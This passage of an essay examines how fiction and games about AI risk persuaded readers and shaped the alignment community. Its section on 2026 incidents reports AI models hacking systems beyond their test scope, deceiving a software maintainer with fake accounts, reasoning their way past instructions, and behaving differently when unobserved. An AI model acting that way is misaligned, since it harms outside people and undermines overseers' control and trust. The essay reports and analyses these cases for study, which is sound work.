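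The best result comes from Hungary, where Simonovits, Kezdi and Kardos, in *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye*, randomly assigned young adults to play either an unrelated game or one that put them in the position of someone from the Roma minority. The second had a very large effect for a single online game. It reduced prejudice by half the gap between far-right and centre-right voters, and it cut the share who intended to vote for the far-right party by ten percentage points.

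Interactivity can therefore help or get in the way, probably depending on whether the player's power matches that of the character they are playing. In *Universal Paperclips* the match is quite good, since the AI is supposed to be in control. But the *Spent* result raises the possibility that someone watching over the player's shoulder would learn more from Lantz's game than the player, because they would see an intelligent person neglecting dinner to increase a number.

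Players of both *Spent* and the Hungarian game have to understand other human beings, who want much the same things as they do, so neither game tests whether playing helps people reason about an agent with an alien goal. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having one group play *Universal Paperclips* and giving another a two-page explanation of instrumental convergence. Researchers would then ask both groups what an AI that cared only about postage stamps would do if its owner reached for the off switch, or offered to make it care about something else. If the players' answers were no better than the readers', that would cast doubt on the most distinctive claim for games.

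### The case for fiction

Max Harms is a researcher at MIRI who writes novels about AI in his spare time. In 2025, on the day his novel *Red Heart* came out, he published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, the fullest case on LessWrong for using stories to change minds. It begins with Ronald Reagan, who watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenage hacker who nearly sets off a nuclear war, and then ordered a review of national security that led to new rules on hacking. Another example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read about atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel. He remembered the book in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power, and set out to prove Rutherford wrong.

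Harms gives five reasons why fiction might persuade people better than nonfiction:

- People find a detailed account more believable than a general one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.
- Readers don't feel they have to argue with a character, whereas an essayist they disagree with can seem like an opponent.
- A thriller keeps people reading. Harms has talked to many laypeople who finished *AI 2027* but would never have read a technical paper half as long.
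- A novelist can settle a disputed question by decree, such as whether an AI really wants power or is only playing a part, and go straight on to the consequences.
- Jokes, excitement and a sense of what is cool stay with people longer than a statistical analysis does.

The point about attention has the best support from the experiments, and the point about arguing fits Green and Brock's finding that absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes. The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because Harms picked cases in which somebody saw a film or read a book and then did something important, and there is no list of the films that presidents watched without acting on them. Reagan also liked *The Day the Earth Stood Still* so much that he kept telling people, including Mikhail Gorbachev, that an alien invasion could bring the United States and the Soviet Union together, but that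 idea didn't become policy.

Harms accepts that most people choose their careers for reasons other than fiction, and that his love of *Dune* and his interest in superintelligence might both come from the same inborn disposition. He names Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász as AI researchers for whom HPMOR was important, but doubts the common claim that it did more for the Rationalist community than the Sequences. He himself arrived through Yudkowsky's technical work.

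The comments add a little to the evidence on numbers. The person who selected the essay for LessWrong's front-page recommendations recalled a group at a 2014 CFAR reunion looking for questions that would split it in half. The first that did was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" Half is a larger share than in any of the LessWrong censuses, but people at a CFAR reunion are very far from a random sample, and this is a memory from more than ten years earlier. Another commenter said Harms's *Crystal* trilogy was a major reason they became concerned about AI safety. It helped them understand that an intelligence might differ from ours in kind as well as in speed, and they went on to read Bostrom.

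A sceptic can reply that if an idea needs a story, it has not been shown to be true. If the argument for AI risk is good, people should be able to accept it as an argument, and if they accept it only after 300 exciting pages, the excitement may be what persuaded them. Harms's list supports this objection, because its first item is the conjunction fallacy, which means that fiction persuades partly by exploiting an error. The experiments support it too, since Green and Brock's readers responded to a supposed dream much as they did to a supposed news report, and Appel and Richter's came to believe false claims about exercise. A talented novelist who thought AI was harmless could presumably use the same methods to make readers stop worrying.

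Harms concedes most of this. He calls his reasons "dual-use", meaning that they apply to falsehood as well as truth, except possibly the one about defensiveness. Even that exception is doubtful, since a reader who has stopped arguing will also accept false claims. He once told an important person at a party that Disney didn't own Disney World, because that was true in a science fiction novel he had read years before. He advises writers to get the facts right and point out what they are unsure of, so that readers stop and think for themselves. This is good advice, but it depends on the writer's honesty and competence, which readers can't easily check.

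Being moved by a story is no evidence for its conclusion, as the sceptic says, but that doesn't make the story useless or the reader irrational. A story can help people who reject an argument because they can't picture its conclusion and so never examine its steps, rather than because they have found a flaw in it. Someone who says that no AI could deduce much from a few video frames might reconsider after reading *That Alien Message*. The support for Yudkowsky's claim comes from his aside about bits rather than from the plot, but the people trapped in the simulation make the reader care enough to follow the aside.

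For the same reason, a story is better at showing that something could happen than that it will. If every step in the plot holds up when the reader checks it, the outcome is possible, but the reader needs other evidence to judge how likely it is. A reader who becomes curious after finishing a novel and then reads the arguments critically has lost nothing by starting with the novel. Turner seems to have done roughly this, since *Superintelligence* was what convinced him. It is more worrying when a reader is convinced by the novel alone.

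### From an opinion to a job

Even if a story changes someone's opinion, that is still far from a change of career. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2015), a meta-analysis of health experiments, found that when researchers succeeded in changing people's attitudes, intentions shifted by 0.5 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.37. Changing people's confidence that they could act shifted behaviour by 0.46. Some of the effect was lost between intention and behaviour, even though most participants could have started the actions straight away.

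The *Spent* players who supported help for the poor but didn't sign the petition are a more striking example. Signing would have taken them a few seconds, whereas a student who moves into alignment research may have to learn a lot of mathematics, find a new supervisor, explain the decision to puzzled parents and turn down a better-paid job. The student also has to stick with that decision for years.

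Rahmani and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. The average effect was 0.322 in laboratories but only 0.112 in the field, where it wasn't statistically significant. They also note that stories tend to change opinions on the particular issue in the plot, with few examples of a story changing people's values more broadly. HPMOR's plot is hardly about AI, so its supposed effect on careers would have to be the broad kind, which experiments have rarely found.

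On the other hand, these experiments could easily have missed such an effect, because they measure averages and career changes are rare. Suppose that people's readiness to change careers follows a bell curve, and that only those more than three standard deviations above the average actually do it. That is about 135 people in every 100,000. Now suppose that a story moves everybody up by 0.24 standard deviations, which is close to the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found. The threshold is now only 2.76 standard deviations above the new average, and the number of people past it is about 290:

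P(Z > 3) ≈ 0.00135

P(Z > 2.76) ≈ 0.0029

In this calculation, a shift that would barely show in most readers more than doubles the number who change careers. The bell curve and the threshold are invented, and the calculation assumes that the shift lasts and is the same for everybody. In an experiment with 274 students, the size of Green and Brock's largest, the expected number of career changes would be less than one with or without the story. So small average effects in the laboratory are compatible with a story having led a few dozen people to change careers, provided that enough people read it, but they don't show that this happened.

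HPMOR's keenest readers also spent months or years with the story and could then go on to LessWrong and CFAR. Experiments on a single story leave all of that out, and it may be what leads someone from holding an opinion to taking a job. Harms's brother-in-law had no such help. He grew up watching *Alias*, a television series about a spy, and in high school he aimed to become a federal agent, but he now works in tech because that's where the good jobs were.

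## What do stories and games get wrong about AI risk?

In the 2000s, when Yudkowsky tried to explain advanced AI, more than half of his listeners asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He responded in October 2007 with an essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Fictional evidence means a story's events treated as observations about the world. According to LessWrong, he had been using the phrase since a talk in 2003. A little over two years after the essay, he published the first chapter of HPMOR.

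In the essay he objects to starting a discussion of the future from a novel, not to writing one, so he wasn't breaking his own rule. HPMOR also contains few claims about AI that anyone could mistake for a forecast. *That Alien Message*, which he wrote the year after the essay, comes closer to breaking the rule, because a reader could easily come away feeling that they had watched a superintelligence at work.

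### How a plot starts to feel like a memory

Yudkowsky thinks people treat the *Terminator* films more like a historical case from somewhere else than like a prophecy. He points out that people who had seen them didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. But when someone hears about a plan to build a very clever AI and says "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", they sound just like someone citing the fall of a medieval city-state.

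Yudkowsky once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion about connecting brains to computers, somebody argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect it to make people much cleverer, and cited a character in *Marooned in Realtime* who had such a connection and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that he was arguing about someone who had never existed. The book showed only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to what he expected to happen.

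Stories mislead partly because a novelist has to commit to one version of events. A forecaster can say that she doesn't know how an AI would get money, or can give three possibilities and a probability for each. In Yudkowsky's example of a novelist trying this, the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% probability, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45% probability. A whole book like this would be very hard to read, so the novelist picks the sword, and that is what readers remember.

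Films also shape which futures people ask about. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, and either answer assumes that it will be like one of them. He explains the problem in terms of bits of evidence. Suppose it would take 100 bits to pick out a world as specific as the one in *The Matrix* from all the equally likely alternatives. After 98 bits, four candidates would remain, and two more bits would settle it. So nearly all the evidence is needed just to justify considering that world, and someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" is considering it without that evidence.

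### Ten likely steps

Imagine a story about an AI takeover with ten steps. A company trains a very capable AI, the AI acquires a goal that nobody intended, the company's tests miss it, and so on to the end. Suppose each step is 80% likely, given that everything before it has happened. A reader who stops to check any one of them will find it plausible. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

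or about 11%.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Now the author has the AI escape at a weekend, when the office is empty. This detail will make the story more convincing to most readers. But if the AI is equally likely to escape on any day, the chance of the whole plot falls from 11% to about 3%. Yudkowsky calls such details burdensome, because each is another thing that has to be true, and a short label like "the *Matrix* scenario" makes it easy to miss how many there are.

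Scenario writers can fairly reply that they never meant to predict those exact ten steps. They chose one path among many to show what a takeover could look like. If there are 20 separate paths and each has a 1% chance, the total is 20%, so the low probability of any particular path shouldn't reassure anyone.

This reply works when the details are replaceable. In Gwern's story, the researcher could have gone to bed early instead of going out drinking, and the AI would have taken over anyway. The reply also works against people who misuse the multiplication. In 1961 a sceptic could have divided a moon landing into 50 steps, given each a 90% chance, and concluded that the project had about a 0.5% chance of success. That calculation leaves out retries, which engineers make when a step fails and an AI might make too.

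The reply fails if every story depends on the same doubtful step. Suppose all 20 stories need an AI that develops lasting goals of its own, and the chance of that is 10%. Then the chance that any of them comes true is at most 10%, however many such stories people write. The reply also doesn't help a reader who prepares for a story's details, for example by hiring somebody to watch the logs at weekends.

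Listing many paths can mislead people too. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described five kinds of motive an AI might end up with, from a desire for something completely alien to a slightly wrong version of helpfulness. Patel replied that he wasn't sure the list had raised his estimate of the danger, and that "the process of enumeration itself can increase your probability." Someone who starts with a vague estimate of 10% may raise it after hearing five vivid possibilities, without having learned anything. Carlsmith answered that he mostly wanted to suggest some hypotheses, since much of the worry comes from not knowing what the motives would be. Both lists and stories are sensible ways to do that.

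### What plots and games need

Some distortions come from the form itself, so even careful writers will find them hard to avoid. Bostrom once asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

| Distortion | Why writers and designers use it | Example |
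|---|---|---|
| One AI with a single fixed goal | The audience can follow what it is doing | *Universal Paperclips*, where the goal is on the button |
| A sudden turning point | It creates suspense | Gwern's program becomes far more capable at three in the morning |
| An opponent with intentions | It creates conflict | Clymer's U3 hides its goals from the company |
| An individual who could save the day | Readers have somebody to hope for | Esther and the enter key in *The Company Man* |
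| A problem with a clever solution | It rewards people for paying attention | The final exam in HPMOR |
| A clear ending | People want to know how it turned out | *Universal Paperclips* can stop when the universe has run out of matter |

Few works have all six. HPMOR's exam, which isn't about AI, teaches readers to expect that a desperate problem has an answer and that the clues are already in front of them. Games depend on this expectation even more, because players complain when a designer leaves in an obstacle that no one can get past.

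### AI behaviour in 2026

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay, nobody could compare these plots with a real case of an AI acting against its makers' wishes for many hours, but by late 2026 there were several such cases.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. It was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

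The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July during a test with internet access deliberately switched on. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs.

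The stories were most accurate about means and ends. In one of the four cases that Anthropic assessed, Mythos 5 was trying to publish a piece of software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money, so it tried to get money. When that failed, it found another way to get an email address. Players of *Universal Paperclips* would recognise this as instrumental convergence on a small scale. The fake accounts also resemble the manipulation in many of the stories. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, from iTnews, reports that an agent in another UK run left its login details where other agents could find them, and later wrote instructions for working together.

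The models' goals were much less like those in the stories. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents, or tried to evade oversight. Clymer's U3 deceives people because they would oppose its plans, whereas Mythos 5 deceived a stranger to solve a puzzle somebody had set it. The next user might have given it an unrelated goal, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

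The models were also less single-minded than a paperclip maximizer. An unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When researchers added clues that the attack was not authorised, it attacked much less often.

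Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the UK incident in a simulation and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test. With 16 such edits, the model still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they just asked it about the situation, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person.

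A fictional AI that knows about the harm and doesn't care would behave in much the same way. But Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a duller explanation. The model was trained to give good answers to questions, and that training may not have carried over to long, difficult tasks. They also found that the model often gave bad reasons for saying the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. All the bad reasons they identified supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

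Villains in stories about AI usually know what they are doing and lie about it. Mythos 5 seems instead to reason its way to the conclusion that the rules don't apply this time. Some evidence does suggest knowing deception, however. Anthropic found that the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no observer would see its answer. Studies of its internal workings also gave weak evidence that its confidence was sometimes lower than it stated.

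There was no sudden turning point either. The runs in Anthropic's four cases each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company had already seen milder versions of the same behaviour. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after a search of some 141,000 records had missed it. In the UK case, AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The team was a little like the alert employee in a thriller, but spotting such things was its ordinary job.

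The choice that may have mattered most looked like a product decision. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. Staff found the second version much more usable, and tests showed only a small difference in alignment, so the company released that one. It now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Gwern's researcher, who kept his experiment just under the reporting limit, is a better guide to this sort of decision than Esther.

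Those exercises also teach nearly the opposite lesson to HPMOR's exam. The security task in which Mythos 5 went looking for money could not be solved within its proper limits. The right response was to say so and stop, but the model acted as though the task had to have a solution.

This case has no clear ending yet, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause. In AISI's simulations of 100 similar security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. The later models may have improved less than these figures suggest, because they were also much better at noticing when their alignment was being tested.

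### Harm without a villain

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of failure that would be very hard to turn into a thriller. AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

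The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It was impossible to do both, so they had to decide which target to miss. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone costs $108,000, or $1,080 per patient, before any spending on the other 73.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. None of the agents had a hostile goal, or even a different one. Each mostly kept to its own part of the program. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Those three differences accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across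 the five models.

The evidence was weaker on a second task, in which the models had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap for Mythos Preview was only three points, and diffused responsibility explained the gaps less clearly. All the models also came from Anthropic, and the tasks were artificial. But the failure is familiar from human organisations, and none of the best-known stories about AI takeover include it.

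This problem does appear in HPMOR, in Harry's speech about heroic responsibility. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues tried something like Harry's remedy, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but this didn't reliably help. It worked best to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

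### Did fiction set the research agenda?

If alignment researchers had learned about AI from stories, they might have prepared for the wrong danger. Early alignment work did focus heavily on a single, very powerful agent with a fixed goal.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, criticised this picture in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). He supported work on AI safety, but thought the classic case for it depended too much on toy thought experiments and on a "brain in a box", a single system that leaps far ahead of everything else. He thought it at least as plausible that AI would take over one task after another, so that the first system able to do everything a person can do would arrive in a world already full of very capable AIs. People would probably see small failures before large ones and have some time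 to respond. The 2026 incidents fit this expectation quite well, and Anthropic itself calls them warning shots.

Garfinkel also criticised the inference from "most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power" to "the AI we build will probably seek power". Most possible ways of building an aeroplane with 100 windows leave at least one open, since only one of the 2^100 combinations of open and shut windows has them all shut. Manufacturers nevertheless build aeroplanes with every window shut. How people design and select a technology matters much more than how many bad versions are conceivable.

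Whether AI advances suddenly or gradually affects what researchers should do. If one AI might suddenly become unstoppable, they can't learn from its mistakes and need a theory beforehand, which was presumably part of the appeal of MIRI's mathematics. If AI advances gradually, they can learn a lot by testing existing systems.

None of this shows that the early priorities came from fiction, and the dates suggest they didn't. Bostrom's paper on the paperclip maximizer and Yudkowsky's worries about alignment both date from about seven years before HPMOR, and Lantz took his theme from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

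The picture also has an argument behind it, which Carlsmith sets out in an essay on the assumptions in Yudkowsky's work. Suppose we want people to be happy and build an AI that wants them to smile. In ordinary life, happy people tend to smile, and an AI with modest powers would do some good by telling jokes. A much more powerful AI can choose from far more possible worlds, including ones where it has paralysed everybody's face. If smiling and happiness are unrelated across that larger range, the world with the most smiles will be no better for us than one picked at random. If we also assume that some agent will become powerful enough to search that widely, we reach something like the paperclip story without relying on fiction.

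Carlsmith doubts parts of the argument, pointing out that nothing in it is specific to machines. By its logic, two people with slightly different ideas of happiness might be paperclip maximizers relative to each other, which suggests that something is missing from the argument. But his objections are to the premises and don't depend on films about robots.

The researchers' own picture was also more complicated than the one in the games and stories. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" without any clearly separate goal. On this view, an AI might develop a consistent goal only later, as it sorts out its own contradictions. *Universal Paperclips* shows only the end of that process, when the AI already has a consistent goal.

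Films probably didn't set the agenda for early researchers, who largely ignored robot armies. Fiction's influence on the idea of a single agent with a fixed goal is harder to judge, because the idea is convenient for both novelists and mathematicians. Fiction may have helped keep that idea in people's minds after arguments had put it there. Yudkowsky's slip about Vinge shows that novels influenced early discussions of AI even among people who were on guard against them. The paperclip maximizer, which philosophers use to make an argument, is also somewhat like a fictional character.

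The research community's small size may have mattered more than fiction. Transformer quotes a paper on claims that AI systems scheme against their makers. The paper warns that worried researchers may "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours." It doesn't mention novels, and attributes the problem to confirmation bias in a close-knit group.

Even in 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues described the alignment of AI teams as an area with a lot left to explore. This also has an ordinary explanation, which is that for years the usual product was one model talking to one user, so companies trained and tested models for that.

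## Whom did this route attract, and whom did it put off?

HPMOR's readers joined a community made up mostly of young white men. In *2014 Survey Results*, 87.2% of the people who took LessWrong's census were male, 86.1% were non-Hispanic white, and their mean age was just under 28. Twelve of the 1,503 respondents were Black. About 80% of respondents were atheists.

| Census | Male | White, not Hispanic | Students | Mean age |
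|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 87.2% | 86.1% | 36.8% | 27.7 |
| 2022 | 88.5% | 82.7% | 20.3% | 30.1 |
| 2024 | 91.6% | 77.9% | 18.9% | 32.0 |

The 2014 percentages are shares of everyone who took the census and the later ones are shares of those who answered the question, but this changes the figures by less than a percentage point.

The rising male share is misleading because that column records sex, not gender. If we count people by the gender they gave, women made up 11.7% of the answers in 2014, 13.1% in 2022 and 11.7% in 2024. The share of transgender women roughly tripled over the decade, which offset a fall in the share of other women.

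The average age of respondents to the LessWrong census rose by about four years over ten years. *2022 Survey Results* notes that the average age on a college campus hardly changes, because new students replace the old ones, while Britney Spears's fans probably grow old together. LessWrong is somewhere in between.

Alignment researchers have a similar profile. In a survey of about 125 of them, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. The organisers recruited nearly all respondents through LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which may exaggerate the similarity. But software engineering and physics are also about 80% male, and many alignment researchers come from subjects like these, so their backgrounds can explain most of the gender imbalance without any effect from Harry Potter fan fiction.

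### Women, and other outsiders

The only published breakdown by sex suggests that the story about a clever, arrogant boy did not fill the forum with boys like him. It comes from a thread about how to attract more women to LessWrong, in which a user compared how men and women had found the site, using data from the 2011 census.

| Found LessWrong through | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 33% | 17% |
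| A friend | 18% | 10% |
| Overcoming Bias | 18% | 29% |
| Other blogs | 13% | 24% |
| A search engine | 8% | 9% |

Only 92 of the 1,090 respondents were women, so 33% of them is about 30 people. Even if the census had been a random sample, the true gap for HPMOR could be from about 6 to 26 points. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but it might explain the gap for friends.

A plausible explanation is that fan fiction already had many female readers, while the blogs that linked to LessWrong had fewer. But the same percentages imply that about 165 men came through HPMOR, more than five for every woman. Women were roughly 16% of the people who came through the book and 7% of everyone else. The female share had tripled since the first census in 2009. It would still have more than doubled without HPMOR's arrivals, so the book explains only a small part of the rise.

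Sonia Joseph does not match the average HPMOR reader. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2023), she first read the story at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She was an ambitious, neurodivergent Indian American who felt out of place at her suburban high school in Massachusetts, and she says the story "very much appeals to smart outsiders." She looked for Yudkowsky's other writing, which led her to the Rationalist community and effective altruism.

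"Smart outsiders" may describe the audience better than "young men" does. In the 2014 census, 7% of respondents said they had been diagnosed with autism, and another 11% had diagnosed themselves. These figures cover all respondents, however they found the site, so they don't show that HPMOR attracted them.

### People who stayed and had complaints

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey is the best evidence of how people in the field felt about what had brought them into it. Respondents said how they felt about each of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, and whether it had helped or hindered them in doing good. Open Philanthropy classed ten of the 34 as Rationalist or close to it. The instructions encouraged criticism, even if it was based only on a gut feeling.

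Many of the 34 items drew no negative feelings. Leaving out neutral answers, Open Philanthropy found that the Rationalist items drew negative feelings more often on average than the others, and that people more often said the Rationalist items had hindered them. But some Rationalist organisations and writings did very well, one did badly possibly because few people had an opinion of it, and the item with the worst score wasn't Rationalist.

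The same items could still do a lot of good overall. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1, 3 or 10 points each time it had helped somebody slightly, moderately or a lot, and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance. A workshop that helped three people a lot and moderately hindered two would score 30 − 6 = 24 points, while a newsletter that slightly helped all five would score 5. Yudkowsky's writing was among the most helpful influences by this measure, and CFAR and LessWrong were not far behind.

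Open Philanthropy didn't publish the scores of the items people disliked, so this isn't evidence against HPMOR in particular. People may also have held back criticism, because Open Philanthropy could see who had written what and, according to its account of the method, leaders of MIRI and CFAR had advised on the questionnaire.

In the 2022 LessWrong census, users were asked to answer honestly whether LessWrong is a cult. Of the 169 who answered, 17 said yes and 46 said maybe. Some were presumably joking, since the question came just after one about strangers in hooded robes.

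As Rose warned about the 2020 survey, people who left aren't in the data. Suppose 1,000 people read HPMOR, 20 of them end up in the field, and four of those 20 have complaints. A survey of the field will find complaints from 20% of these readers, whether the book put 50 of the others off AI safety for good or 500. Complaints from people who were only partly put off suggest that others left for similar reasons, but don't show how many. To find out, somebody would have to track down people who read the book or went to one meetup and never came back.

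### A small circle

People who have read the same books and already know each other can work together quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that when he was choosing members for a new team, he had to vet strangers, whereas somebody he knew was "just so much easier." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. On LessWrong a researcher can get detailed comments much sooner. Shared reading presumably helps too, since two people who know the Sequences can skip many definitions.

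Transformer raises the concern that the same habits keep out the people most likely to notice a mistake. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing an error, independently of one another, all five will miss it about once in 400 times. If they all learned to think about the problem from the same essays, and so miss the same errors, all five could miss it nearly 30% of the time.

Some outsiders think this has already happened in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. A common answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong,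 admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough to get in.

Funding also links this circle. Coefficient Giving, the funder that ran the 2020 survey under its old name, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

Academics are in a weak position to complain about this, because most of them ignored the subject for years. A journal that received a paper on alignment in 2012 would have had trouble finding a reviewer who took the question seriously, let alone one who knew anything about it. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated so far that overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Academic neglect and poor peer review are a good explanation of how the circle formed, but a much weaker excuse for keeping it closed now that, according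 to Naomi Saphra at Harvard, computer science students are flocking to the subject.

The circle can also make it harder to deal with bad behaviour. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live, work and date within a handful of buildings in Berkeley and San Francisco. A person there who complains about a colleague may risk their job, their home and most of their friendships.

Joseph, who had loved HPMOR as a teenager, later described mistreatment in the community, and Bloomberg Businessweek reported her account. Her account alone can't show how common such treatment was or whether it was worse than in other young, mostly male industries, and it isn't evidence about the book. But counting every researcher HPMOR brought in as a success leaves out what happened to them after they arrived.

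### "A fan fiction author"

Yudkowsky admitted in 2015 that his fiction had attracted sneering. It has attracted much more since, as the people he influenced have become more important.

When Emmett Shear briefly took over OpenAI in November 2023, 404 Media led with the news that he had been a character in HPMOR, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He appears near the end as a Quidditch player who falls off his broomstick. The reporter admits to not having read the book, but suggests that Shear's familiarity with Yudkowsky's arguments helps explain why the board picked him. That may be right, though Shear's acceptance of the argument for AI doom is much better evidence for it than the cameo, which was a birthday present. In a piece about Yudkowsky, the New Statesman (2025) summed up HPMOR as Harry defeating Voldemort "with facts and logic", then moved on to *Project Lawful*, which is easy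 to mock even from Yudkowsky's own description.

Attacks on this route became more serious in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post got more than a hundred million views within a day. Eight days later, Duncan (2026) argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that to judge the warning we have to understand the people giving it. He calls HPMOR a "recruiting pipeline" and heads one section "The gospel according to Harry Potter".

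Gyges (2026) goes much further in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, calling Yudkowsky "a fan fiction author" and everyone else in AI safety a smokescreen for the group around him. This is a silly description of a field with about 1,100 full-time workers, whatever some of them do in their private lives. Calling him a fan fiction author is also selective, since he had been running an AI institute for ten years before he published any Harry Potter fan fiction.

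These critics are mostly not objecting to the book. Many readers have complained that Harry is insufferable or that the bullying storyline drags on, and they can be completely right without affecting anyone's view of AI. Duncan's objection is about trust, and it is stronger against some warnings than others.

Coxon's post was partly testimony about what people inside the companies believe. He gave up shares two months before he would have owned them, which is good evidence that he meant it. But sincere people can share a mistake. If twenty researchers got their fear of AI from the same author and have spent ten years among friends who share it, they shouldn't count as twenty independent witnesses. Duncan is right about this, and Transformer makes the same point about reviewers.

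Pointing to Yudkowsky's hobbies doesn't refute an argument that anyone can check. They have no bearing on whether an AI that wants paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off, or on the records of what Mythos 5 did to a stranger's software project in July 2026.

Even some people who despise the community acknowledge Yudkowsky's power as a philosopher. Gyges quotes a well-known OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, saying that Yudkowsky's circle has made itself very hard to take seriously. In the same exchange, Roon calls Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century".

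Nobody has measured how much the fan fiction has hurt the field. Critics would have found other things to laugh at without it. One example, which Duncan also describes, is a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, with a choir of 28, at which the organiser told nearly 500 people that he didn't think they were going to make it. But HPMOR was most useful around 2011, when few outsiders were paying attention, and has become most embarrassing now that the field wants legislators to listen.

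The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the case for AI doom without mentioning Harry Potter. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) starts instead from the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. *AI 2027* is a fairer target than HPMOR because its authors offered it as a forecast. Pinker points out that 2027, which they had considered the most likely year when they published, was only six weeks away when he wrote, though he acknowledges that their median estimates were later.

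Pinker objects mainly to the idea of intelligence behind such scenarios. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes him as saying that they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can know only what it learns by observation and experiment. If he is right, *That Alien Message* greatly overstates how much a mind could deduce from a few frames of video.

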